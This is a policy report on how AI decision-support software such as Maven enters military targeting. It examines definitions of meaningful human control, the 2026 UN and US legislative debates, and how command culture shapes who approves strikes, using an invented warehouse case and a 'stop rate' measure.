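# Command Culture and Human Control over Military AI

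## How a strike is decided when AI is involved

Military targeting means choosing what to attack, planning the attack, carrying it out and checking its effects. NATO defines a target as any area, structure, object, person or group against which its forces could use a lethal or non-lethal capability. The United States defines the word more narrowly and reserves the right to follow its own doctrine in allied operations. Until recently, large staffs did nearly all of this work by eye and by hand. Software that uses artificial intelligence (AI) now does much of the searching, sorting and ranking. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that by early 2026 it was licensed to every US combatant command, a headquarters that runs American operations in a region or a field such as space.

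Armed forces that use such software insist that people remain in charge. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, wrote in March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco). The value of that assurance depends on who makes the decision and what has happened to the information before it reaches them.

### Who may order an attack

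In an armed force, orders pass down a chain of command from the political leadership, through generals and admirals, to the crew of a single aircraft. A commander holds authority at one level of the chain and is accountable for the consequences of using it. A staff of officers and specialists helps the commander prepare decisions but has no power of its own to order an attack.

Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) gives the journalist Shashank Joshi's description of how the American military divides the work. The commander asks for options. An intelligence directorate builds a database of thousands of possible targets and "no strike" lists of buildings such as schools. A "weaponeer" matches targets with munitions, and a lawyer tells the commander what the consequences of various strikes would be. Planners then turn the database into a war plan, which the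 operations staff use to write orders for the flying units.

Strike approval authority is the formal power to order an attack on a particular target, and not every commander has it for every target. A government may keep it for itself. A general may hold it for a whole theatre of war, or may let the officer on the spot decide whether to strike a lone vehicle in the desert but keep the decision for any building in a city. Rules of engagement are orders that set out when, where and against whom a unit may use force, and they are often stricter than the law. Commanders change these rules during a campaign. They also change which systems operators may switch on, and *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) recommends this practice as a model for governing military AI.

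### One target, from first image to damage report

This example is invented, but its steps follow American and allied practice. Enemy soldiers are assembling attack drones in a warehouse on the edge of a river town. Across the yard is a furniture workshop where forty people work during the day.

The process begins with raw data. Previously, one analyst watched drone video for hours, another read intercepted messages and a third compared satellite photographs from different weeks. They would find the warehouse if one of them noticed the lorries and told the right colleague. Image-recognition software now marks vehicles and unusual activity in the images, and other programs link those marks to an intercepted call or a resident's post about soldiers in the street. Maven takes in more than 179 data feeds, according to the reporter Katrina Manson (GZERO Media, 2026). Since large language models,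 the technology behind chatbots, were added, the system can process about 5,000 targets a day, up from 1,000.

An analyst then has to establish what the building is. Without AI, the analyst checks the lorries, messages and older records against each other, considers whether the place might be a depot for farm machinery, and looks it up on the no-strike list. Today software can propose a label with a confidence level, which the analyst confirms or rejects. When the target is a person, the software may rely on habits. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) describes target lists that flag people whose daily patterns correlate with those of existing suspects. Such a correlation is a reason to investigate further, but it is much weaker evidence than a sighting. Analysts and software both do poorly with outdated records.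 After a US missile hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, in 2026, Defense One reported a preliminary Pentagon finding that the school had once been part of the military base next door. The Defense Intelligence Agency had apparently missed the change.

Nominating the warehouse means formally proposing it for attack. The analyst used to write up a file, and a board of officers argued over where it belonged on a common list. Software can now produce the ranking. *AI Decision Support Systems* (Rosen and Anderson-Samways) gives an example in which analysts receive a ranked list with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of civilian harm for each entry. They pick a target and ask for strike options, and the system pairs available aircraft with suitable munitions. In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine that allows a greater role for AI at this stage, according to *USA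 : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), which draws on documents seen by Bloomberg. If the software ranks the warehouse third of sixty, an officer can still move it up or down, but an officer who has time to review only the first ten entries will not see the targets ranked below them.

Before anyone approves the strike, specialists estimate the collateral damage, meaning the harm to civilians and their property. To do this by hand, they draw circles around the aim point, count the homes and people inside, and repeat the estimate for a smaller bomb or a different hour. A sample target card in slides from the International Society for Military Law and the Law of War (ISMLLW, 2018) lists "D:250, N:12", apparently the expected casualties by day and by night, and further down the restriction "Night time attack only". Software can redo the estimate whenever someone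 changes the weapon or the hour.

A military lawyer also advises on whether the warehouse is a lawful target, whether the attackers have taken all feasible precautions, and whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. There is no formula for judging whether the harm would be excessive. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that machines may carry out some of the technical tasks, but the people who plan, decide on or execute an attack must themselves determine that it is lawful, and they remain accountable for that judgement. In the invented case, the only civilians near the warehouse at night are two watchmen, and the staff recommend using a small bomb after midnight.

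The file now goes to the commander who holds approval authority. In the American process, as a Joint Chiefs of Staff student guide sets it out, the commander decides in phase four, after the staff have developed and ranked the targets and analysed the weapons. Officers used to send such requests up the chain of command by briefing, telephone and slide. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes this manual process as inefficient and open to error. With Maven, officers send the same request up the chain on a screen.

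At dusk the soldiers start loading drones onto lorries, a development similar to one in Rosen and Anderson-Samways's own example. The analyst asks for new options that use only the aircraft already overhead, and the system returns one, with a warning that the available bomb has a larger blast radius. Some of the workshop's staff have not gone home. With the lawyer's advice, the commander has perhaps ten minutes to weigh letting the drones escape against a higher civilian toll. The commander still makes that judgement, but nearly every number behind it came from the software.

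If the commander approves the strike, software can now write the order in the right format, send it to the unit and track the lorries if they move. Staff officers used to type the orders themselves. The aircrew still release the bomb, and they can break off if they see something wrong. Analysts then compare pictures from before and after the strike, judge whether the drones burned and try to establish whether the blast killed anyone in the workshop. Image software can mark the damaged buildings for them, but it cannot show what is under a collapsed roof. If their report is mistaken, the error enters the records that staff will use to choose the next targets.

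Speed is the main attraction of using AI in targeting. Probasco found that roughly 20 people in an American corps using Maven matched the performance of the most efficient targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000. Army leaders hope to reach 1,000 decisions an hour on whether to choose or dismiss a target. If 20 people divided those decisions evenly, with one person making each, they would have 72 seconds per decision.

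### Decision support, autonomous weapons and the "loop"

The software in the warehouse case is a decision-support system, which sorts data, nominates targets or proposes courses of action for a human to accept or reject. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. In a comparison of the two for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun place autonomous weapons only in the phase of targeting when the attack is carried out, while decision support can run through the whole targeting cycle.

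People decide in advance what type of target an autonomous weapon may attack, in what area and for how long, and the weapon then finds the particular object. If it mistakes a baker's van for an army lorry, it attacks unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it.

In practice, the border is less clear than the definitions suggest. Some classifications count a landmine as an autonomous weapon, although it contains no AI, while the U.S. Department of Defense's main policy on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), excludes mines. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* complains that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning and that people use several narrower terms interchangeably.

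Officials and engineers often describe these arrangements by the human's place in a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding and firing:

- A human in the loop must approve each action. The crew of a Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, are in the loop when they run it in manual mode, because the system detects and selects a target but they have to engage it.
- A human on the loop can watch and stop the system. In the Patriot's "auto-fire" mode it engages the target by itself while the crew supervise.
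- A human out of the loop does neither. The retired US general Ross Coffman gave Schogol, a Pentagon reporter, the example of a weapon whose sensor detects movement and which then fires automatically. Coffman said that America's adversaries are developing such weapons.

The same Patriot battery appears twice in that list because its crew had chosen a different mode each time. Blanchard and Bruun conclude more generally that configuration, rules of engagement and command can determine what a system is as much as anything inside the machine.

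### Why decision support always counts as "in the loop"

A decision-support system only makes recommendations, and a person has to turn a recommendation into an attack. By definition, then, there is always a human in the loop, whatever that person does. A commander who approves sixty files in an hour without opening any of them counts as being in the loop, just like one who spends the hour studying the warehouse file.

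American policy has the same gap. The U.S. Department of Defense's DoDD 3000.09 requires weapons with autonomous functions to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". But the directive does not cover software that only recommends targets, because such software is not a weapon. In mid-2026 the House Armed Services Committee proposed to close part of the gap. Its version of the 2027 defence bill would have the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 had already ordered an update of the directive. The reasons seem to have been different, judging by a letter to the defence secretary a week later, in which the US senator Gallego (2026) asked about safeguards in case the update sped up fielding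 or curtailed human judgement.

Critics doubt that formal approval by a human ensures meaningful control. The legal scholars Dorsey and Bo (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that these systems can limit or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, describes someone who merely confirms the software's output as "structurally present but functionally absent". He worries most about options that never reach the commander. If the software proposes one building and drops the alternatives, the commander can only approve or refuse that one.

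Talbert argues from cases and doesn't measure how often this happens. Staffs have always filtered what commanders see, and analysts left things out long before computers did. But a commander could ask the analyst why a depot was missing from the list. When far fewer people handle far more targets, there may be nobody in the room who can explain an omission.

Even a person who sees all the options can trust a machine too much or too little. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, even when other evidence contradicts it. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice when one should have followed it.

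Armed forces can choose who decides on a strike and how high that person is in the chain of command. Some keep strike decisions at senior levels, while others delegate them to lower ranks, an approach known as mission command. There are opposing views on which arrangement makes human control over military AI more real. One is that people close to the action judge best, because they can compare the machine's output with what is in front of them. The other is that senior people judge best, because they will have to answer for the result.

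## What makes human control meaningful

Diplomats, lawyers and philosophers use the phrase "meaningful human control" to distinguish a commander who studies the warehouse file from one who approves it without opening it. Roughly, human control is meaningful when a human's judgment can change the outcome and someone must answer for that outcome. The people who use the phrase disagree about whose judgment counts and when that person has to exercise it.

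### Where the phrase came from

In April 2013, the British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase into use by calling for a rule of international law requiring "meaningful human control over individual attacks". The group is named after the treaty article that requires states to review the legality of new weapons. The British government had said that its weapons would always be under human control, and Article 36 wanted to know how much control that meant. Later that year, the group explained in a memorandum for diplomats what its rule would require. The people who plan and launch an attack need to know the target area, the reason for proposing each object as a target, and what the weapon will do there. A human has to start the attack by a positive act, and those responsible must answer for the results.

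A general's approval of a whole air campaign would not satisfy a requirement for human control over individual attacks, and neither would an order to destroy every tank in a province. But the requirement does not specify how large an individual attack may be, so a force could call a raid on forty vehicles a single attack.

Two years later Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre wrote a primer for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that reduced the idea to three conditions. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to ensure that they act lawfully. Designers must have built and tested the weapon, and the force must have trained its operators, so that their control is effective. Under this last condition, part of the control is exercised during testing, perhaps years before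 any attack. Horowitz and Scharre took existing practice as their baseline, since a definition that most ordinary weapons would fail is little use for judging new ones.

In 2018, the Delft philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven drew on theories of moral responsibility to give an account of meaningful human control. Their "tracking" condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. Their "tracing" condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly blame them for its effects.

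In the warehouse case, workers still in the furniture workshop are a reason to wait. If the staff and their software would choose the same bomb whether or not the workers had gone home, tracking fails, no matter how many officers signed the file. Tracing fails if the officer who signed doesn't know how the software counts civilians and the engineer who does know never expected to be held responsible for an attack. On this account, having a person press the button is neither necessary nor sufficient for control.

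Merel Ekelhof, a Dutch legal scholar who studied how air forces choose their targets, argued in articles of 2018 and 2019 that human control belongs to the targeting process as a whole. She thought the debate missed most of that control by focusing on one operator at the last moment. Her example was aircrew who drop satellite-guided bombs on coordinates that others chose before take-off. They sometimes bomb through cloud and may never see the target. Few people would call such a strike uncontrolled, because other people have identified the building, estimated the civilian harm and picked the bomb.

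Her description fits the warehouse case well, where the analyst, the weaponeer, the lawyer and the commander each have part of the control. It also shows how control can be lost without anyone giving it up. Each person may rely on a check that somebody else was supposed to make, and when all four get their information from one program, the same mistake can mislead all of them.

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes that people make decisions about autonomous systems even earlier. Some machines act too fast for a person to follow, some work in swarms too large to watch, and others, such as a surveillance submarine on a long voyage, do so little for so long that the person monitoring them loses focus. Devitt bases the proposal on the advance care directive, in which a patient specifies which treatments doctors may give once the patient can no longer decide. In an "advance control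 directive", commanders would decide beforehand, with expert advice and without time pressure, what an autonomous system may do in foreseeable situations. They would prepare using simulations that slow down fast systems or speed up slow ones so that a person can follow each decision. Devitt calls this command because the commander remains accountable without directly controlling the system.

Devitt proposes a method and leaves the legal and operational limits of any particular directive to its drafters. The medical comparison is limited because a commander decides about strangers rather than about their own body, as a patient does. An enemy who guesses the terms of a military directive will also arrange matters to exploit it, which an illness cannot do. Drafters might miss details such as the workers who stay late in the workshop. Much would depend on how the directive requires the system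 to respond to situations its drafters did not foresee.

### The written standards in late 2026

None of these definitions has become law. The American standard in Directive 3000.09, "appropriate levels of human judgment," omits the word "control." The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in 2023. American diplomats have defended "appropriate" as deliberately flexible, arguing that no single level suits every weapon and situation. Xiaodon Liang observes in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) that the phrase has lacked a clear definition.

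The directive counts a weapon as autonomous, and so subject to its rules, even if a human on the loop can override it. But it sets no standard for the officer deciding on the warehouse strike, who works only with recommendations. The broader ethical principles the Pentagon adopted for all its AI in 2020 call for personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care", which raises the same difficulty.

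The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to specify what human control requires in its draft of the 2027 defence bill, which it finished on 10 June 2026. As Liang describes the provisions, operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene, shut it down and take manual control. They must receive adequate monitoring data, and the system must keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon's operational test office would check that systems work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt, although the administration's budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds. A central register would record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The draft forbids the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it leaves out the ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Gillibrand had proposed. While proposing these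 limits, the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI.

These sections cover military AI as well as autonomous weapons, so their scope is wider than the directive's, but most of the listed safeguards suit machines that take action themselves. An officer reading a ranked list already has an off switch and manual control, so requiring them adds little. The record of data and logic would help more, because the officer could question it.

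In the summer of 2026, all this was still committee text. It would bind the Pentagon only if the full Senate passed it and it survived negotiations with the House, whose own committee chose instead to extend the directive to mission planning.

International talks have run for longer under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) has drafted possible rules. Its draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which no longer included the word "meaningful". UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a side event at the September session with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

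The formula's position in the draft also mattered. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records that the Chair moved it from the section on existing law to the section on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. There it looks like an addition to the law, which some states did not want.

In August 2026 the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep the provisions of the July draft, which banned weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires, listed four practical measures for human judgement and control, and required systems to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The ICRC also wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. A bus, by contrast, may be a lawful target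 while it carries soldiers but may be back in ordinary use by the time the weapon finds it.

The text shrank in the last days of the talks. On 3 September the Chair sent the paragraphs on the human role to an informal evening session, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), so the public record does not show how states bargained over them. The group adopted its report the next day. IBTimes UK's *US and Russia Quietly Strip Ethics and Human Review Safeguards* (2026) says that American and Russian diplomats reportedly removed a provision for human review of targets that AI selects. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, cites anonymous sources as saying the diplomats also deleted "predictable and reliable" during the final 15 hours. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots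 ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged that the report fell short of the progress states had made but was enough to start negotiating a treaty.

States also differed over the meaning of the words that remained. In another United Nations transcript, made by speech recognition, Türkiye says for the record that references to human judgment and control create no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct control. Türkiye interprets them as allowing a weapon to carry out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human authorised earlier. This resembles Devitt's directive, but without the simulations and deliberation that Devitt would require first.

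The adopted report describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari finds "combination" much looser than the "functionally integrated" components of an earlier draft. The earlier wording excluded a weather station that helps a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. Under the new wording, sensors and analytical software may count as parts of a weapon merely because they can feed information into a targeting cycle that includes one. The definition could therefore cover some decision-support software.

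When an officer approves each strike, however, that approval is an intervention, so the arrangement seems to fall outside the description. A 2024 draft partly addressed this problem by including weapons that need "only nominal human input after activation". Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) welcomed that sentence as protection against bad-faith readings. The 2026 formula sets no minimum for how much thought an intervention must involve.

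The Review Conference of the convention met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' work. Midway through the week, the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Russia and the United States had long opposed new binding rules. They argued that existing law suffices, according to a Reuters story carried by ThePrint. The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but no commitment to make it binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

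*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft text changed on the last night of negotiations. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. At about two in the morning, the draft still called for states to negotiate an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, negotiators had removed both that phrase and the verb "negotiate" after Russia objected. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, nevertheless called the outcome a significant achievement. For at least the next two years, armed forces will set their own standards for the people who approve strikes.

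### Five tests for the person who approves

Definitions of meaningful human control overlap more than the diplomacy suggests. Devitt quotes an early formulation by the philosopher Peter Asaro, who wrote in 2012 that a person who verifies targets and starts an attack needs enough time to deliberate, suitable training and good information, and must be accountable. The freedom to say no is implicit in Asaro's list. Adding it gives five tests of an approver's control: information, competence, time, freedom to refuse and answerability.

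An approver who sees only the machine's summary fails the test of information, even when the summary is correct. Suppose it reads "drone assembly site, confidence 91 per cent, two civilians at night". If the software has confused the warehouse with the workshop across the yard, every line may contain that mistake, and rereading the summary will not expose it. The approver needs at least one piece of evidence from another source, such as a dated photograph or a call to the analyst. A date on the underlying record might have raised doubt about the school in Minab. More data does not always help, because nobody can read 179 feeds.

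It is easy to mistake seniority for competence. A colonel with 25 years' service might hear that the software recognises 90 per cent of weapons depots and conclude that a building it flags has a 90 per cent chance of being one. But if the city has 10,000 buildings, of which 100 are depots, and the software also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others, it will flag 90 depots and 495 other buildings. Before anyone looks at further evidence, a flagged building has about a 15 per cent chance of being a depot (90 out of 585). The colonel may know the law and the enemy thoroughly and still misjudge most of the flagged buildings. Horowitz and Scharre's condition on training would have to include knowing how to interpret such figures, along with practice on cases where the particular system fails.

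A force can calculate how much time its approvers have for each target. One approver facing 1,000 targets in 24 hours has 86 seconds for each, without sleep or meals. Twenty approvers sharing them have about 29 minutes for each target. If they work twelve-hour shifts, only ten are on duty at once and the figure falls to about 14 minutes. Targets also arrive in bunches. If half of them come within four hours, the ten people on duty have less than five minutes for each. A force can also calculate how many approvers it needs. If a careful look takes 15 minutes, 1,000 targets a day require 250 hours of work, or 21 people on twelve-hour shifts. These figures assume 1,000 targets a day, while US Army leaders hope to reach 1,000 decisions an hour.

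Extra approvers help only if they have the authority to approve strikes, so a force short of time has to decide whom to trust with that authority. It can delegate downward or appoint more deputies at the top. Either way, twenty approvers will probably differ somewhat on how much civilian harm is acceptable, whereas one overworked general would at least apply a single standard.

A commander can keep the formal power to refuse a recommendation but lose the freedom to use it. For example, a captain might be allowed to reject any recommendation but have to write a page to justify each rejection, and nothing to justify an approval. The captain's superior posts a daily count of targets struck. When the captain rejects a building, the software nominates it again on the next shift, and a tired colleague approves it. To judge how free the captain is, an inspector would learn little from the regulations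 and more from asking how many recommendations the unit refused last month, whether the refusals held, and what happened to the careers of the people who made them. If the unit refused none of several thousand recommendations, the software might be superb, but more likely people have stopped checking them. Freedom to refuse narrows further when some options never reach the commander, which worried Talbert.

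A force can appear to satisfy answerability by putting an officer's name on every strike. An inquiry might then punish that officer for a wrong approval, even though the officer had only 86 seconds, a summary and no training on the software. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", in which the human absorbs the blame for a failure over which they had little control, as the front of a car absorbs a collision. Under Devitt's conditions for responsibility, a person is not morally responsible for a decision that someone forced on them or whose outcome they could not have foreseen. Punishing the officer would be fair only if the arrangement had passed the other four tests. An inquiry should also cover the people who accepted the software, set the pace and decided how many approvers to appoint.

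Few people in the warehouse case pass all five tests alone. The analyst knows the building best but has no power to refuse the strike, while the commander has that power but knows mainly what is in the file. On Ekelhof's account, they can share the work, provided that the analyst's doubt reaches the commander and the commander acts on it before the bomb falls.

### A working measure: the stop rate

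That proviso suggests a way to compare different arrangements. The stop rate is the share of a system's wrong recommendations that humans stop in time:

stop rate = chance of noticing × chance of refusing once noticed × chance the refusal arrives in time

The measure was devised for this report and has no standing in law or doctrine. Information, competence and time mostly affect the first factor, and freedom to refuse affects the second. Answerability is not a separate factor, but it may make people check more carefully or, if they fear blame for a missed target, refuse less often. The table applies the formula to two imaginary groups, using invented figures.

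| | Notices the error | Refuses once noticed | Refusal arrives in time | Stop rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior cell | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.315 |
| Forward unit | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.324 |

The senior cell has lawyers, databases and specialists, and it notices most errors. But its members work for a general who wants results, and they let half of the errors they notice go through. The forward unit has fewer means of checking and misses more errors, but its members speak up. In both groups, about two-thirds of the wrong recommendations end in a strike, though for different reasons. Someone who believes that soldiers near the target notice more than a distant staff can swap the two groups' values in the first column, which changes which group does better. Experiments on how often people follow wrong advice show roughly what values are realistic.

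Because the factors multiply, improving the weakest one raises the stop rate most. If the senior cell became as willing to refuse as the forward unit, its stop rate would rise from 0.315 to 0.567. If better target-checking software instead raised the cell's chance of noticing an error from 0.7 to 0.9, its stop rate would rise only to 0.405. A force that responds to every mistaken strike by buying better software may therefore be neglecting the weakest factor.

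If both groups checked each recommendation and their errors were independent, together they would stop about 54 per cent of the wrong ones. The actual improvement would probably be smaller, because groups that read the same summary are likely to make some of the same errors. The second check also takes time.

The third factor depends on what happens if nobody answers. It is close to 1 when a strike needs approval to go ahead, because even a slow refusal prevents the strike. If the strike proceeds unless somebody objects, a refusal has no effect after the deadline.

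A unit could stop every wrong strike by refusing every recommendation, so any comparison of stop rates must also count the correct recommendations that people reject. Suppose each group receives 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. On average, the senior cell lets through 68.5 wrong strikes and the forward unit 67.6. If the senior cell also refuses 2 per cent of the 900 correct recommendations and the more outspoken forward unit refuses 10 per cent, the senior cell loses 18 proper targets and the forward unit loses 90.

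The forward unit has prevented 0.9 more wrong strikes but missed 72 more targets, so its record is better only if a wrong strike is more than 80 times as bad as a missed target. Some people would accept that ratio if the wrong strike hit a school and the missed target was an empty lorry, but few would if the lorry carried drones that killed people the next morning.

The formula also counts only the wrong recommendations that the software makes. It leaves out the software's omissions, such as a depot it never listed or a safer option it dropped. A force also cannot calculate its own stop rate from the records it usually has reason to keep. A wrong strike may leave physical evidence and lead to an inquiry, but a refusal can be assessed only if someone records it and later checks whether it was right. The Senate committee's register of near misses would be a start, if units reported to it honestly.

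## Centralised and decentralised command, and where they come from

Who decides on the warehouse strike, a general's staff or a forward unit, is only part of what people mean when they call an army centralised. *Understanding Command and Control* (Alberts and Hayes, 2006) distinguishes three questions about any organisation: who holds the right to decide, who has the information, and who may talk to whom. A general can reserve the decision on the strike but know only what the analyst sends up. If the decision belongs to a captain instead, he may still have no permission to call the neighbouring unit, which has a drone over the same yard.

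In their sense, a person holds a decision right when others accept that person as the authority on a particular choice. Law and regulation can confer the right, but so can custom, merit or force of personality. They treat this as the most basic of the three questions, because whoever decides usually shapes who talks to whom, which largely determines who gets the information. Events can also change who decides, without anyone rewriting an order. A platoon that drives into an ambush, for example, reacts first and then tells headquarters what it has done.

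Alberts and Hayes want to position an organisation by how it actually operates, which may differ from its regulations or its leaders' description of it. They also expect it to occupy a range of positions. An intelligence section may work quite differently from a supply section, and both may change when a crisis becomes a war. No organisation sits at the extremes, and they point out that even Stalin could hardly have controlled every aspect of Soviet society personally.

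Targeting software such as Maven mainly changes who has the information. The same ranked list of targets can appear at a corps headquarters and in a company commander's vehicle. Because both levels now see the same information, a force can let either the general or the company commander decide.

### What command culture is

Command culture means the habits, training and incentives that determine who makes decisions in practice and who may disagree. The historian Jörg Muth used the term as the title of a 2011 book. His definition, which *The Differences in Military's 'Command Culture'* (2015) quotes, starts from how officers see themselves. The definition above is wider and also covers their subordinates, because an officer's self-image matters little if a sergeant who objects loses a promotion. People often mistake four other things for command culture.

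If Muth's *Command Culture* is even roughly right, an army's command culture can't be inferred from its country's type of regime. The book compares how the American and German armies chose and taught their officers between 1901 and 1940. According to World of Books' summary, the Germans came from a closed, authoritarian society but received a very open-minded military education, while the Americans came from a democracy but received an outdated education that limited their initiative.

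National character is another possible explanation. A reviewer for HistoryNet opened with the common view that armies tend to reflect their societies, and listed an almost unquestioning acceptance of authority among German traits. On that view, the German army should have been the more rigid of the two. National character also can't explain why the services of a single country, such as the American army, navy and air force, divide decisions differently.

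Written doctrine is also a poor guide, because two armies could use the same words to mean opposite things. NATO defines mission command as centralised, clear intent with decentralised execution. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* notes that writers restate this as "centralised planning and decentralised execution", which leaves very little to subordinates, since execution is decentralised even in the Russian understanding of command. The paper therefore argues that only the intent should be centralised.

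Communications technology limits how far command can be centralised, but it doesn't determine how far it is. *Mission Command at Sea and Command by Veto*, an article in an Australian army journal, gives the example of Captain Arthur Phillip, who reached Australia with his fleet in 1788. He had orders to found a colony at Botany Bay but chose Sydney Cove because he judged it a better site. He had little or no contact with his superiors for several years, so nobody could have overruled him. Captain John Collins of HMAS *Sydney* did have a radio at the Battle of Cape Spada in 1940, but he told headquarters neither his position nor his plans. A transmission could have given him away, and nobody expected him to report. Command culture shows most clearly when the link works and using it carries no risk, because a general who can call the platoon can then choose whether to leave it alone.

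### Four ways to divide a decision

Mission command is decentralised command in which superiors state the purpose and limits, and subordinates choose the means. If the plan fails, subordinates are guided by the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and desired end. In the river town, a general might write, "Keep the drones from reaching the crossing before Friday, and spare the workshops." A captain could then bomb the warehouse, block the road or wait for the lorries to reach open country. The American air force colonel and strategist John Boyd compared the arrangement to a contract, in which the subordinate promises to serve the superior's purpose and gets wide freedom in choosing how to do it.

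A general who gives detailed orders specifies the building to strike, the bomb to use and the time of the attack. The captain decides only how to carry out the order. Detailed orders suit operations whose parts must fit together exactly, but they work badly when events depart from the plan, such as when lorries start moving earlier than expected.

In command by negation, a naval arrangement, subordinates act as they think best and report, and a superior steps in only to forbid. *Mission Command at Sea and Command by Veto* traces it to the Second World War. Until then a captain could follow a battle from the bridge, but radar and sonar produced more information than anyone could combine there, so the US Navy set up a separate room, the Combat Information Centre, to assemble it. Aircraft and guided weapons then made attacks so fast that no captain could stay alert and informed around the clock,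 and captains began to let warfare officers decide when to use certain weapons. The officer announces an intention and may assume approval unless the captain objects. Under *JP 3-32*, the American joint doctrine for operations at sea, the subordinate must act without delay and keep the commander informed.

This is narrower than mission command, because the warfare officer mostly picks from a set of planned responses to an attack, and the captain is usually in the room or on the circuit. Navies also reserve some decisions for the captain or a higher headquarters. Captains in the Australian navy never delegate the firing of strike weapons to a warfare officer, and a higher headquarters plans and approves a Tomahawk cruise missile mission before the ship launches the missile.

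If a machine replaces the warfare officer, command by negation has the same form as a human "on the loop". Silence counts as consent in both, so the superior's control depends on having time to object. Suppose a ship detects a missile 28 kilometres away, flying at 700 metres a second, so it will hit in 40 seconds. If the officer takes 20 seconds to identify the missile and announce a response, and the interceptor must launch 10 seconds before impact, the captain has 10 seconds to object. Software that displays its chosen response after one second could leave the captain 29 seconds, but only if its designers make it wait; if it fires at once, the captain has no time to object. With human officers, a captain also learns over months which ones panic, and can ask an officer why a blip looks hostile.

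Air forces have their own formula, centralised control with decentralised execution. One air commander decides which aircraft go where, and the crews decide how to fly the mission. In *Evolving the Command and Control of Airpower*, Mulgund traces centralised control to a worry in the Second World War that separate chains of command would dilute an air force's strength. According to Coleman's *Distributed Control* (2023), the US Air Force based its doctrine on the formula for more than 45 years. In 2021 it switched to "centralized command, distributed control, and decentralized execution". The addition of distributed control reflects a fear that a capable enemy will attack headquarters and cut their communication links. A wing on a remote airfield would then have to keep planning on authority it received earlier.

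Mulgund still expects senior commanders to centralise the execution of some operations, including nuclear strikes, politically sensitive missions, and attacks on high-value or time-sensitive targets. The warehouse at dusk, with the drones already on the lorries, is a time-sensitive target. A force that describes itself as decentralised might therefore send the decision on whether to strike it up the chain of command when there is least time to do so.

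| Arrangement | Who decides | Who needs the information | Who talks to whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission command | Superior sets purpose and limits, subordinate chooses means | Mainly the subordinate, who must also know the intent | Up, down and between neighbours, with long silences if links fail |
| Detailed orders | Superior, including the means | Mainly the superior | Reports go up, instructions come down |
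| Command by negation | Subordinate, unless the superior forbids | Both, at the same moment | Subordinate announces, superior speaks only to object |
| Centralised control, decentralised execution | Air commander assigns aircraft and tasks, crews choose how to fly them | Headquarters for the whole campaign, crews for the local scene | Headquarters to crews, often through controllers |

### Who may fire and who is able to

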